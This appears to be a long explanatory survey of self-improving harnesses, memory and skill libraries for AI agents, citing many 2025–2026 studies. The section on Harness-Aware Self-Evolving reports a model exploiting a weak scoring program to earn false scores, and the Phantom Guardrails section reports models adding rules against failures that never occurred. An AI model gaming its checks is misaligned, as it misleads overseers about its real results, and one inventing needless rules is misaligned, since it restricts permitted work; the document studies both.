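In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a better harness on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark. Xia and colleagues then tested the harness on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. Earlier methods started from the same harness and had the same number of candidates.

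| Method | Search tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained least on the search tasks and most on the other benchmarks. This difference did not appear on the held-out legal tasks, where every method improved and Meta-Harness tied with RRSI. Tasks from the same benchmark share a format and grading method, so a harness can fit the benchmark as a whole without memorizing any single task. When Xia and colleagues removed all the limits, the search score rose to 92.8 and the average on the other benchmarks fell to 40.3.

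A model graded the legal tasks and two of the three other benchmarks, so a harness might have become tuned to the grader's preferences. But RRSI also raised scores on engineering problems graded by simulators and test programs, including a benchmark not used in the search. In coding, a harness found by searching on Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Verified from 82.0% to 83.8%.

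These results meet the held-out half of the definition, but do not clearly meet the other half. In the legal experiment, RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per task, 55% more than the starting harness's 1.56 million, though far fewer than the 3.80 million used by the harness from the search without limits. Xia and colleagues did not give the starting harness the same extra tokens, so some of the four-point gain may come from the added computation.

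Other researchers are pursuing similar remedies. *HarnessCompass* (2026) constrains the search and optimizes components one at a time. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes SkillEvoReg, which randomly hides parts of a written skill from the agent during training tasks. This resembles dropout, a standard way to stop a neural network from relying on particular combinations of features.

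### Long games

Wang and colleagues found the opposite of their Terminal-Bench result in long games, using the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The score for each level is based on the square of the ratio of human moves to agent moves, so an agent that takes twice as many moves as a human gets a quarter of the credit.

The experiment started from VISTA, a harness that people designed for these games. In the baseline, the agent could revise its strategy but not its harness. The second version also let it keep notes, and the third added the ability to write its own skills, tools and hooks. Every version had at most 2,000 moves per game.

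| Model | Fixed harness | Editable notes | Editable notes, skills, tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The full version beat the fixed harness by about 80% with both models. In 12-hour runs on five EdgeBench games, including the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator, harness scaling beat sequential refinement by about 11% on average.

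Several features of these games favour a harness that changes. The models had a lot of room to improve, the rules were unfamiliar and the games gave detailed feedback during play, whereas a Terminal-Bench test only shows whether the agent passed. A game is also long enough to make a tool worth writing. Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen and, with only notes, cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it built one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

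The budgets equalized the number of moves but not the amount of computation. The scoring rule did not count thinking or running tools, and Opus 4.8 made 169 calls per game to read, write or run parts of its harness in the full version, compared with 24 when it could only edit notes. Part of the gain may therefore come from more computation between moves. The experiment is good evidence that changing the harness helps during a long, unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show that the resulting harness is better for other tasks, because the agent tailored each harness to a single game and Wang and colleagues did not test it on another.

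ARC-AGI-3 now leaves much less room for improvement. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in OpenAI's harness, though not in the benchmark's default one. The difference between its scores in the two harnesses shows that the harness still matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that an agent could have written the better one.

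### Which models write good harnesses

An agent that improves its own harness has to write useful changes and then benefit from them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately by pairing different proposers and task models on three benchmarks. They scored each task before the proposer saw any evidence from it, so every score came from a held-out task.

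The best and worst of seven proposers were never more than 3.1 points apart, and the ranking changed between benchmarks. On SkillsBench, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced an average gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, both wrote a skill with the same steps in the same order, including a filter that the agent had previously forgotten. The 3.1-point gap is small compared with the differences between task models, but the gains were mostly in single digits, so a better proposer could still make a noticeable difference.

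The benefit depended much more on the task model. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from a base of 20.7%. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, and Opus 4.6, which already solved 74.2% of the tasks, gained 2.6. Better notes do little for a model that doesn't keep following them. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, and when it did, it followed the skill 14% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 96% and 76%. Qwen3-32B's average score for following its instructions also fell during a run, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end.

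Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found clearer differences between proposers in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. They gave each of five recent models a simple harness, a limited number of test runs and full control of the search, and based the final score on hidden tasks. Seven of the ten pairs of models differed clearly, with Claude Opus 5 ranked first and GPT-5.6 Terra last. Newer models tended to do better than older ones from the same developer.

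In the first study, the proposer mostly wrote skills within a fixed procedure, whereas in the second it could change all the code and had to decide what to try, what to test and when to stop. A small model may be able to explain why a run failed without being able to manage a long engineering project.

Gains in HarnessOpt-Bench also depended heavily on the starting harness. Ursekar and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that a search achieved. The following table converts these shares into percentage points.

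| Benchmark | Score of starting harness | Average gain on hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0% | 31.0 points |
| GAIA | 47.5% | 8.6 points |
| GAIA | 59.6% | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 0% | 30.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | 10.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 38.0% | 1.2 points |

A large gain over a poor harness may therefore only bring it level with harnesses people have already built. Starting from the standard simple harnesses, the best combination of model and coding tool reached about 78% on document questions and 76% on research questions, beating the best ready-made harness on both. It reached only about 45% on Terminal-Bench, where one ready-made harness scored 61%, and it also fell short on GAIA. On three of the four benchmarks, the new harnesses kept only part of their gain when used with other models.

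In *HarnessDev*, Wu, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to create and improve harnesses. The models' harnesses matched or beat established human designs on writing and machine-learning experiments, but lagged behind them on coding and research. Gains from later improvements were unstable, carried over only partly to held-out tasks and depended strongly on which model ran in the harness.

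Even a gain on hidden tasks may come from extra attempts. In one HarnessOpt-Bench run, Claude Opus 5 first rewrote the harness to research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. Later versions raised this to four, five and six times. This may be a sensible way to get more correct answers, but a developer could also run the original harness six times without searching for a better one. *Doc2Harness* (2026) points out that scores on such tasks cannot distinguish a better harness from more search at run time. It treats a harness as ordinary software whose features an evaluator can list and check one by one. These checks can show whether a model built the harness it was asked for, but not whether that design makes the agent better at its work.

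## Memory that builds up across tasks

An agent with a frozen model can carry lessons from one task to the next only through its context window. The simplest method is for the agent to write the lessons down and read them again later.

Lessons saved across tasks can also fill the context window. Suppose the web shop agent writes 300 tokens of lessons after each task, about one long paragraph. After 200 tasks, the lessons take up 60,000 tokens, or 30% of a 200,000-token window. That is enough space for about 17 turns at 3,500 tokens each. Even at Fable 5.2's cached price, rereading the lessons adds about $1.80 to a task of 150 calls. At ten tasks a day, the lessons alone would fill even a million-token window in eleven months.

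The harness can merge lessons into shorter ones, but this may remove the details that made them useful. It can drop lessons, but then it has to identify which ones the agent no longer needs. Or it can keep them all in an external store and retrieve a few for each task, which helps only if it retrieves the right ones when the agent needs them.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Merging can fail abruptly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a run on AppWorld using Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrote the agent's entire memory at every step. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse. Compaction can lose information in the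 same way within one task, but here a single rewrite erased the lessons of the whole run. This is one recorded case, so it doesn't show how often memories collapse.

Their own method, ACE, never lets a model rewrite the whole memory. The memory is a list of short entries, each with a strategy, a fact or a common mistake. Every entry also has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. ACE divides the work among three roles:

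1. The Generator attempts a task with the list in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the trajectory and draws lessons from what worked and what failed.
3. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries.

Ordinary code merges the entries into the list and removes any that mean nearly the same thing as another entry. A bad update can therefore spoil only a few entries.

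In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so no stronger model supplied the lessons. The table shows scores on AppWorld and two financial tests: FiNER, where the model labels terms in company filings, and Formula, where it calculates with them. In rows marked "practice", the agent learned from separate training tasks. In rows marked "during the test", it learned from each test task after attempting it.

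| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, practice, correct answers given | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, practice, no answers given | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, during the test, no answers given | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, during the test, no answers given | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, so it learns almost as much without the correct answers as with them. FiNER gives no such signal, and an agent that learned from its own unchecked labels there did worse than one with no memory. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, ACE scored 59.5 on AppWorld during the test, but that agent had also practised beforehand.

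All these scores come from tasks the agent had not yet learned from, which makes ACE stronger evidence of lasting improvement than most searches for better harnesses. However, the comparison does not include an agent without memory that gets extra attempts. ACE slows the memory's growth but does not stop it. In the Meta-Harness experiments, ACE used more than four times as much context as a more accurate harness found by search. Caching cut the cost of input by 82.6% in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but cached lessons still take up space in the context window.

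### Searching for a memory design

ACE's memory is a list because people designed it that way. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) have a model design the memory instead. In their system, ALMA, each memory design is a Python program with two main functions. One runs after a task and extracts what is worth keeping, and the other runs before a new task and fetches what is relevant. The program can use a database, a graph or several stages of model calls.

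The search picks earlier designs from an archive, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. GPT-5 reads their code and logs and writes a new design. The search scores this design by having an agent gather experience on one set of tasks and then use the memory on another. ALMA produced 43 designs in 11 steps, and the researchers tested the best one for each benchmark on new tasks. The table gives average success rates on four text-based games and simulations.

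| Memory | Agent with GPT-5-nano | Agent with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Best of four designs by people | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| Designs found by ALMA | 12.3% | 53.9% |

ALMA's search used only GPT-5-nano as the agent, but the designs it found also worked with GPT-5-mini, a better model. They did not win on every test. On the puzzle game Baba Is AI, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 38.0% with GPT-5-mini and ALMA's design scored 33.3%, though the margin of error is wide.

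ALMA's memory designs varied by task. They stored object positions and room layouts for household chores and text adventures, and strategies for puzzles and dungeons. A format that suits one task may be wrong for another, which is a good reason to search for one automatically. But the search ended before the test began, so the agents did not redesign their memory as they worked. GPT-5, which produced the designs, was also a stronger model than the agents that used them.

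*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system that combines lessons from earlier tasks with a record of the current one. Recuris keeps a list of goals and marks each as pending, done or blocked. A goal counts as done only when a checking program finds proof in a tool's output, regardless of the model's own assessment. When the agent drafts an action that would change something, such as cancelling an order, the harness can hold it back, show the agent the relevant skill and let it redraft the action.

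Between tasks, a separate agent built on Claude Code attributes each failure to the skills, the goal list, the rule for fetching skills or the checks, and repairs only that part. The harness adopts a repair if it fixes the failed task and does not cause too many failures on a separate set of tasks, some of which the agent could already solve.

Yu and colleagues ran this process with one mid-sized model and gave the resulting memory to nine others. On customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, it raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 by 15.6 points, to 87.9%, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 17.8 points, to 76.1%. Removing parts of the memory showed where the gain for the mid-sized model came from:

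| Memory available | Success on shop tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 58.1% |
| Skills only | 60.1% |
| All skills in the prompt at every turn | 65.6% |
| Goal list and checks only | 82.0% |
| Complete system | 83.6% |

The goal list and its checks accounted for nearly all of the gain, mainly because the agent stopped ending conversations before it had made the requested change. The written skills contributed little. Before any learning, the same mechanisms had no measurable effect on four models, so the improvement did come from earlier tasks, through better procedures for tracking the agent's work rather than a growing collection of advice.

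The tasks also have to resemble one another. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks have little in common, the process ran thirteen times and adopted no repairs. Retrying a single task with notes from the failed attempts raised scores there by about three points.

### What written lessons cannot fix

The difference between advice and code is central to Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*. They treat an agent that adapts to one user as a learner and divide its shortfall from ideal behaviour into three parts:

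- Approximation error is what remains even with the best possible harness of a given kind, for instance one that can only add text to the prompt.
- Generalization error arises because the agent has seen only a limited number of tasks, so the harness that fits them best may not suit the next ones.
- Optimization error arises when the update procedure fails to find the harness that best fits the evidence.

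More experience can reduce the generalization error but not the approximation error. Gan and colleagues measured the approximation error by adding user preferences to AppWorld tasks and checking with a program whether Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them. When they wrote the preference into the context, violations fell from 100% to 7% for a payment note format and from 100% to zero for a rule about signing text messages.

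Text worked much less well for preferences that required calculation or inference. The agent still violated 50% of requests to add a character count to a message, 78% of requests to use the customer's usual card, and 44% of requests to keep a running total of payments. A small program that checked the running total and made the agent try again eliminated the observed violations. Better wording might help a little, and a stronger model might help more, but a harness that can only accumulate notes cannot add such a program.

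The other two errors limit how much repetition can help. Gan and colleagues found that a longer memory did not always improve compliance, and that several methods of repeated self-updating fell well short of an agent given the correct preferences. Updates can stall when they also introduce errors. Suppose each update removes half of the remaining errors, but misreadings of the user's feedback add two percentage points. The error rate then settles at 4%, where each update removes two points and adds two back. Further updates don't lower it unless the agent reads the feedback better.

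### Why instruction files keep growing

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions for agents through the histories of 1,867 public code repositories. Both people and agents edit the files that contain these instructions. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

About two-thirds of the lost instructions disappeared in edits that removed at least three-quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite, the median file shrank by 73%. It then grew by 4.8% per edit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

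Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why they added a rule. Adding one is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what would go wrong without it. Testing rules one at a time can mislead, because two rules may cover the same problem. Each then looks unnecessary, but removing both brings the problem back. Testing every combination is impractical, since a file of 39 rules has 2^39 possible subsets, or about 550 billion.

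The chance that a maintainer deletes a rule falls with the rule's age, halving about every three edits. If it keeps falling at that rate, maintainers will never delete most rules. Chakrabarti estimates that share at 74.5%, not counting mass rewrites. If maintainers add ten rules per edit, seven or eight stay permanently, and the file grows without limit. The data were a much worse fit for a model in which old rules survive because they are useful and maintainers delete the weak ones early.

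It is less certain whether long files do harm. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which such files tended to lower task success and raised costs by over 20%. Chakrabarti cites another study in which agents finished faster and wrote less when a repository had such a file. The effect presumably depends on what the file contains.

Adding a file can also hide existing rules from the agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. If the web shop's billing rule is in AGENTS.md and a developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md for private preferences, the agent stops reading the rule without warning.

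### Rules for failures that never happened

Some rules were unnecessary from the start. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small board game to test when a proposer invents a problem. Five models read game records and chose from a menu of four additions to the harness. One addition blocked violations of a "special rule", but the records in the main test contained no such violations. Every move in those records was marked as legal, so the correct response was to add nothing.

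When the records had no noticeable pattern, the models never added the unnecessary block in 60 runs. When some games happened to repeat a square, they added it in 15 of 60, often explaining that repeated moves probably broke a rule. The models could recognize a real violation, since they added the block in all 60 runs when the researchers inserted one.

The invention required three conditions. The pattern had to resemble a rule from familiar board games, as repetition does; patterns that did not, such as a shared column, had no effect in 180 runs. The prompt also had to leave open whether other rules existed and imply that the games contained failures. Changing the prompt on either point eliminated the unnecessary blocks.

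The sample is narrow because one model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. But a loop that could only add rules produced the same fault under a neutral prompt. Its acceptance test kept any change that did not lower the score. After four rounds, 11 of 60 runs contained the unnecessary block, even though every prompt's reported score was perfect. That is about 5% per round, and if the rate stayed constant, 64% of runs would contain the block after 20 rounds.

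A stricter test, which kept only changes that raised the score, still accepted the block in 2 of 60 runs because the same change included useful repairs. The block did no damage in this game, but in an instruction file each such rule takes up space and competes with the rules that matter.

### Crowded skill libraries

A skill library shows the agent only a name and a short description of each skill, and the agent loads the full text when it decides to use one. This saves space in the context window, but the agent has to choose which skills to load from their names and descriptions alone.

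Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured how choosing the right skill gets harder as the library grows. They used SkillsBench tasks on which the right skills were known to help Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pass rate was 8 percentage points lower with a library of 52 skills than with only the right skills, 14 points lower with 102 and 21 points lower with 202.

The loss could come from worse choices of skills or from the longer list of descriptions distracting the model. To separate the two, Song and Wei compared runs in which the agent loaded only the right skills. Those runs passed 52% of the time with the small library and 45% with the largest, a difference that chance could explain. But they fell from 88% of all runs to 53%. By this calculation, worse choices account for about 14 of the 21 points lost.

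With 202 skills available, Haiku loaded no skill in 66% of runs, while Sonnet loaded at least one wrong skill in 14%. In a task about counting coins in a video game, the agent always picked a skill for extracting video frames, whose description seemed to fit the task better than the right skill's did. Song and Wei's conclusion that skill choice matters most rests mainly on Haiku, because Sonnet's results were too uncertain to separate the causes.

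Other studies also found that agents often load no skill at all. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), adding 1,000 irrelevant skills raised the share of runs with no skill loaded from 9.2% to 50.8%, though the skills that agents did load were mostly correct. Studies disagree about how many skills it takes to cause problems. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the drop in performance came between one and ten skills, with little change up to 30. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose correctly 92% of the time among 64 skills, 78% among 128 and 64% among 256. The overlap between skill descriptions probably matters more than the number of skills.

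A skill can do harm even when the agent finds it. *The Regression Tax* (2026) counted 553 cases in which skills turned a failure into a success and 324 in which they did the opposite, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, agents had to search 34,000 skills that other people had written. In the hardest setting, they did barely better than agents with no skills.

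### What pruning, retrieval and retesting can cure

Pruning works better when the person or model doing it knows why each rule exists. Chakrabarti tested this by letting the maintainer attach a comment to each instruction, describing the failure that prompted it and what happened afterwards. The agent that followed the instructions never saw the comments. In an artificial test where the maintainer had to discover hidden requirements from failures, prompts after 51 rounds were 211% larger than necessary without comments and 1.4% larger with them.

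Both kinds of prompt met only 44% of the requirements, about half of what the original instructions achieved, so comments fixed the growth but not the poor learning. In a smaller test on 11 real repositories, a model with reconstructed comments removed 17% of the instructions, and agents then satisfied 44.2% of the requirements. Without comments, the model removed 6% and agents satisfied 37.6%. The repositories' own mass rewrites had removed three-quarters of the text, and agents using them satisfied 37.5%. Removing duplicates, as ACE does, was not enough to keep prompts small. On a set of real user requests, an ACE-style maintainer's prompts were 96% larger than necessary, while prompts with comments were 15% larger.

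The evidence for better retrieval is weaker. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills*, grouping skills in a hierarchy or linking related ones in a graph lets libraries grow larger before accuracy drops, but nobody has compared these methods in the same harness. Song and Wei recommend filtering the library before the agent sees it, but did not test this. The most common failure is that the agent does not notice it needs a skill, which Recuris avoids by fetching skills when the agent drafts certain actions. However, its shop memory had only ten skills, so the result does not show whether this works in a large library. *SkillOps* (2026) combines retrieval with the removal of broken and duplicate skills. It maintained a success rate of 80.5% with 2,000 skills, more than 31 percentage points above the next-best method. Its skills also had formal descriptions of their inputs and outputs that the competing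 methods did not use, so removal may explain only part of the difference.

Retesting is the method that has most clearly kept out invented rules. In one version of their loop, Wang and colleagues accepted a change only if the proposer cited a game with a real failure and a program confirmed that the change prevented that failure. The loop never accepted the unnecessary block, and it accepted both useful repairs in all 60 runs. However, few real tasks have a program that can recognize every failure with certainty. Retesting 200 old lessons by removing each in turn and running 50 tasks each time also takes 10,000 runs, and it still misjudges lessons that duplicate each other.

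Deleting rules that lack evidence can also remove ones that are still needed. As long as the web shop agent obeys the rule about the billing module, its records contain no billing failures, so a program that prunes rules without recent failures would delete that rule. A comment recording the user's request would protect the rule better than any count of how often it helped. Chakrabarti advises developers to exclude safety-relevant instructions from automatic deletion and to have a person approve all other deletions.

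## Whether the model will take over the harness's work

Lesson lists, skill libraries and retests exist because a frozen model learns nothing from its own work. But developers release new models every few months, and each one may make some of this software unnecessary. The argument that progress inside the model will eventually lift the context limit, called the absorption argument here, has four premises:

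1. Context windows keep growing, and so does effective context.
2. Developers can train models to manage their own context.
3. Training can store experience in a model's weights, where it takes up no room in the window.
4. General methods that improve with more computation have tended to replace structure that people built by hand.

### Longer windows

OpenAI's context windows have more than tripled since GPT-5, and its models now find details in them much more reliably. If this continues, many tasks that need compaction today will fit into one window.

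However, agents are also taking on longer tasks. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes coding agents that spent several days developing a first-person shooter, over more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. An agent that makes a call every 20 seconds and gets 3,000 tokens back each time fills a million-token window in less than two hours. In three days it would accumulate about 39 million tokens. Attention over all of that text would take about 1,500 times as many comparisons as attention over a million tokens, unless the model skips most of them. Fowler also notes that a larger window doesn't ensure that the model focuses on the right parts of it.

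### Training a model to manage its context

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained to work across several context windows. When a session approaches the limit, the model compacts its history and continues in a fresh window. OpenAI reported that the model could work on a single task over millions of tokens, and listed better compaction among the improvements in its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In context folding, another trained method, a model learns to open a separate branch for a subtask and later replace the branch with a short result.

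An ordinary summarizing prompt gives the model no feedback on what it should have kept. Training can provide that feedback by rewarding the model for the outcome of the whole task, so a summary that omits something important lowers the reward. But this works only for omissions that affect the reward. If the web shop agent is rewarded for a faster checkout, omitting the rule about the billing module doesn't lower its reward and may even raise it.

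Trained models also still need software to carry out their decisions. A model can output an instruction to drop the first 40 turns, but the harness controls what text the model receives at the next call. Training can therefore teach a model to choose what to keep, but software outside the model still has to store, delete and retrieve the text. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent called EvoHarness-RL. It learned to manage its external notes with fewer and more selective calls to the harness, but it still needed the notes.

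### Moving a harness into the weights

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training can replace a whole specialized harness. Their method has four steps:

1. An automated search produces a harness for one kind of task, with its own tools, checks and written skills.
2. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts training tasks in a minimal harness that can only run shell commands. Before each response takes effect, GPT-5.6 Sol reviews it using guidance from the specialized harness. It either approves the response or makes the smallest correction that follows the guidance.
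3. The researchers fine-tune the small model on the corrected trajectories, which leave out the reviewer's comments.
4. The small model then works alone in the minimal harness.

The tests covered spreadsheets, the simulated apps of AppWorld, and a chemistry task in which the model predicts the starting materials of a reaction.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
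| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialized harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained on each domain, minimal harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Trained on all three at once, minimal harness | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

Training nearly doubled the model's average score in the minimal harness, far more than chance could explain. The trained model's lead over the specialized harness is too small to be meaningful, because each figure comes from a single run on 100 tasks or, for AppWorld, 56 groups of three tasks. Training also saved space in the context window, since the model no longer had to read long instructions and tool descriptions. It used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task than the untrained model did in the specialized harness.

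The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. On the chemistry task, training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs left the small model at 12%. Training on runs that GPT-5.6 Sol made inside the specialized harness lowered the score to 3%, because the small model kept calling tools that no longer existed. When the reviewer knew the correct answers but had no guidance from the harness, the score reached only 15%, half of what the full method achieved. The harness thus supplied procedures that a small model could learn to follow, which neither a stronger model's examples nor the correct answers could provide.

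The trained model did not follow all of those procedures reliably. Ye and colleagues identified 28 habits that the untrained model showed only in the specialized harness. The trained model showed them in 82.3% of the relevant cases on average. It always inspected a spreadsheet before editing it, but it fetched every page of a list in only 40% of cases, whereas code in a harness can enforce such a step every time.

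The method also needs a strong reviewer, so the small model did not improve itself. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning on a model's own trajectories can also make a harness removable, but the result depends on the model's size. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not transfer deep knowledge of a field, and that the model's responses can't fully express some of a harness's functions, including context management. Their results are therefore better evidence that training can teach a model working habits than that it can remove the context limit.

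### Training the model while changing the harness

Other systems change both the weights and the harness. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the trajectories of an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b and decides whether to rewrite the agent's harness or train the agent's weights. In all three reported experiments, Claude rewrote the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

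| Task | First harness | Best harness, frozen model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a program for graphics processors (run time) | about 14,300 µs | 12,483 µs | 1,017 µs |
| Removing noise from gene data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues' experiments don't support their strong claim that training gives a model knowledge of a field that no change to the harness could. The gain on the gene data came from two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers, which a harness could easily include. On the legal task, the training reward came from running the agent's programs on the test cases, so 70.1% is not a held-out score. The study also doesn't show what further harness search would have achieved with the computation spent on training. The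 large speedup of the graphics program is the best evidence for training, because the frozen model had barely improved on its first attempt.

Weng's *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026) calls SIA's evidence provisional, partly because the model that directs the changes is much stronger than the one it improves. Training the model also contributed less than changing the harness in HarnessX, another system that does both. According to TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026), harness changes alone brought an average gain of 14.5% on three benchmarks, and adding model training brought another 4.7%.

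In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a single small model, Qwen3-8B, solves tasks and edits parts of its own harness without a stronger helper. Reinforcement learning updates its weights based on the results, and an edit earns a reward only if the model then produces a better solution with it. On a task of identifying diseases from symptom descriptions, the trained model matched gpt-oss-120b in a harness that Claude Code had written. On a geometry problem, the trained model continued to improve while a version with frozen weights levelled off.

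The same study shows how a model can exploit a weak evaluator during training. The model had to pack circles into a square, and the local scoring program at first didn't check whether they overlapped or extended beyond the edges. The model scored 35.5 with an arrangement that a fixed outside evaluator scored as zero. It then repaired the scoring program, and the system accepted the repair because it made the two evaluators agree on the failed case. Later the model exploited a tolerance that was too loose, and a second repair fixed that. Without the outside evaluator, the false scores would have gone undetected. The model ended with a valid score of 2.636, equal to the best result of Google's AlphaEvolve system.

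Training can also make a model depend on its harness. *WHALE* (2026) describes a method that trains the weights in the current harness, searches for a harness that suits the new weights, and repeats both steps. *JoMoHa* (2026) examines a run that alternates this way on simulated household tasks. In one case, the later weights could still do a task but failed with an earlier harness. In another, the agent failed without the harness. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which changing the harness at test time affected scores more than changing the training method. A model trained alongside its harness may need that harness more than a general-purpose model would.

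### General methods and hand-built structure

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods relying on computation had repeatedly overtaken methods relying on human knowledge, for example in chess and speech recognition. As a more recent precedent, Weng notes that prompt engineering, or wording instructions so that a model responds well, became less important as models got better at following instructions and reasoning.

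Some harnesses are already becoming unnecessary in the same way. Ye and colleagues took the harnesses they had developed for Qwen3.5-9B and gave them to larger models without any training. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 75.0% to 91.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol had little left to gain, scoring 96.4% with only a shell and 94.6% with the specialized harness. On the chemistry task, the harness still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 66%.

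Further training doesn't necessarily remove the benefit of a harness either. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models trained in harnesses that provide different amounts of information, and finds that the advantage of a more informative harness largely persists after training. A model with 3 billion parameters in the most informative harness beat one with 7 billion in the least informative by 14.1 points. These are small models from an older generation, but part of the reason should apply to any model, since training can't supply information about the current situation that the harness leaves out.

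Newer models also benefit from a harness. Hu added an outer loop of planning, coding and testing to three existing agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5. After three rounds, their scores had risen by an average of 52% in relative terms. Three rounds presumably used more computation than one, so the gain doesn't all come from the loop's design.

With strong models, a better harness may mainly save money. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) describes an automated search that started from the coding agent Pi and kept four kinds of change, including better compaction and handing long reading jobs to other model instances. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the new harness performed about as well as the original on 51 tasks, but used 45% to 49% fewer tokens and cost about a third less. Because every token a model reads costs money, a harness can still reduce costs even when the model could do the work in any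 reasonable harness.

Sutton's argument is also weaker against self-improving harnesses than against ones that people write. An agent that tests hundreds of compaction rules and keeps the best uses computation in place of human design. The historical pattern suggests that hand-written rules will disappear, but it doesn't indicate whether trained weights or automatically written code will replace them.

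### Weng: habits move inward, the interface stays

Weng doubts that self-improvement will begin with a model rewriting its own weights. Weng expects that better harnesses will first speed up the research that produces the next model, and that smarter models will then keep harnesses from becoming too elaborate. Many improvements may eventually move into the model, "but the interface with external context and tools should remain." Prompt tricks have declined, but people still have to state their goals, constraints and context, and decide how to judge the result.

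For example, a model could not learn from general training that this user has ruled out changes to the billing module. The developer could train the rule into the weights, but a note takes effect immediately, and the user can read, correct or delete it.

Weng is closer to the absorption argument on memory. People maintain their memories throughout their lives, so Weng expects managing context to become a core part of intelligence rather than remain a job for the surrounding software. The two views are compatible if the model learns to manage its memory while the user's files and instructions stay outside the model.

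### Patel: notes are not practice

Dwarkesh Patel made a stronger case against relying on the harness in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for producing the podcast, and concluded that models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it.

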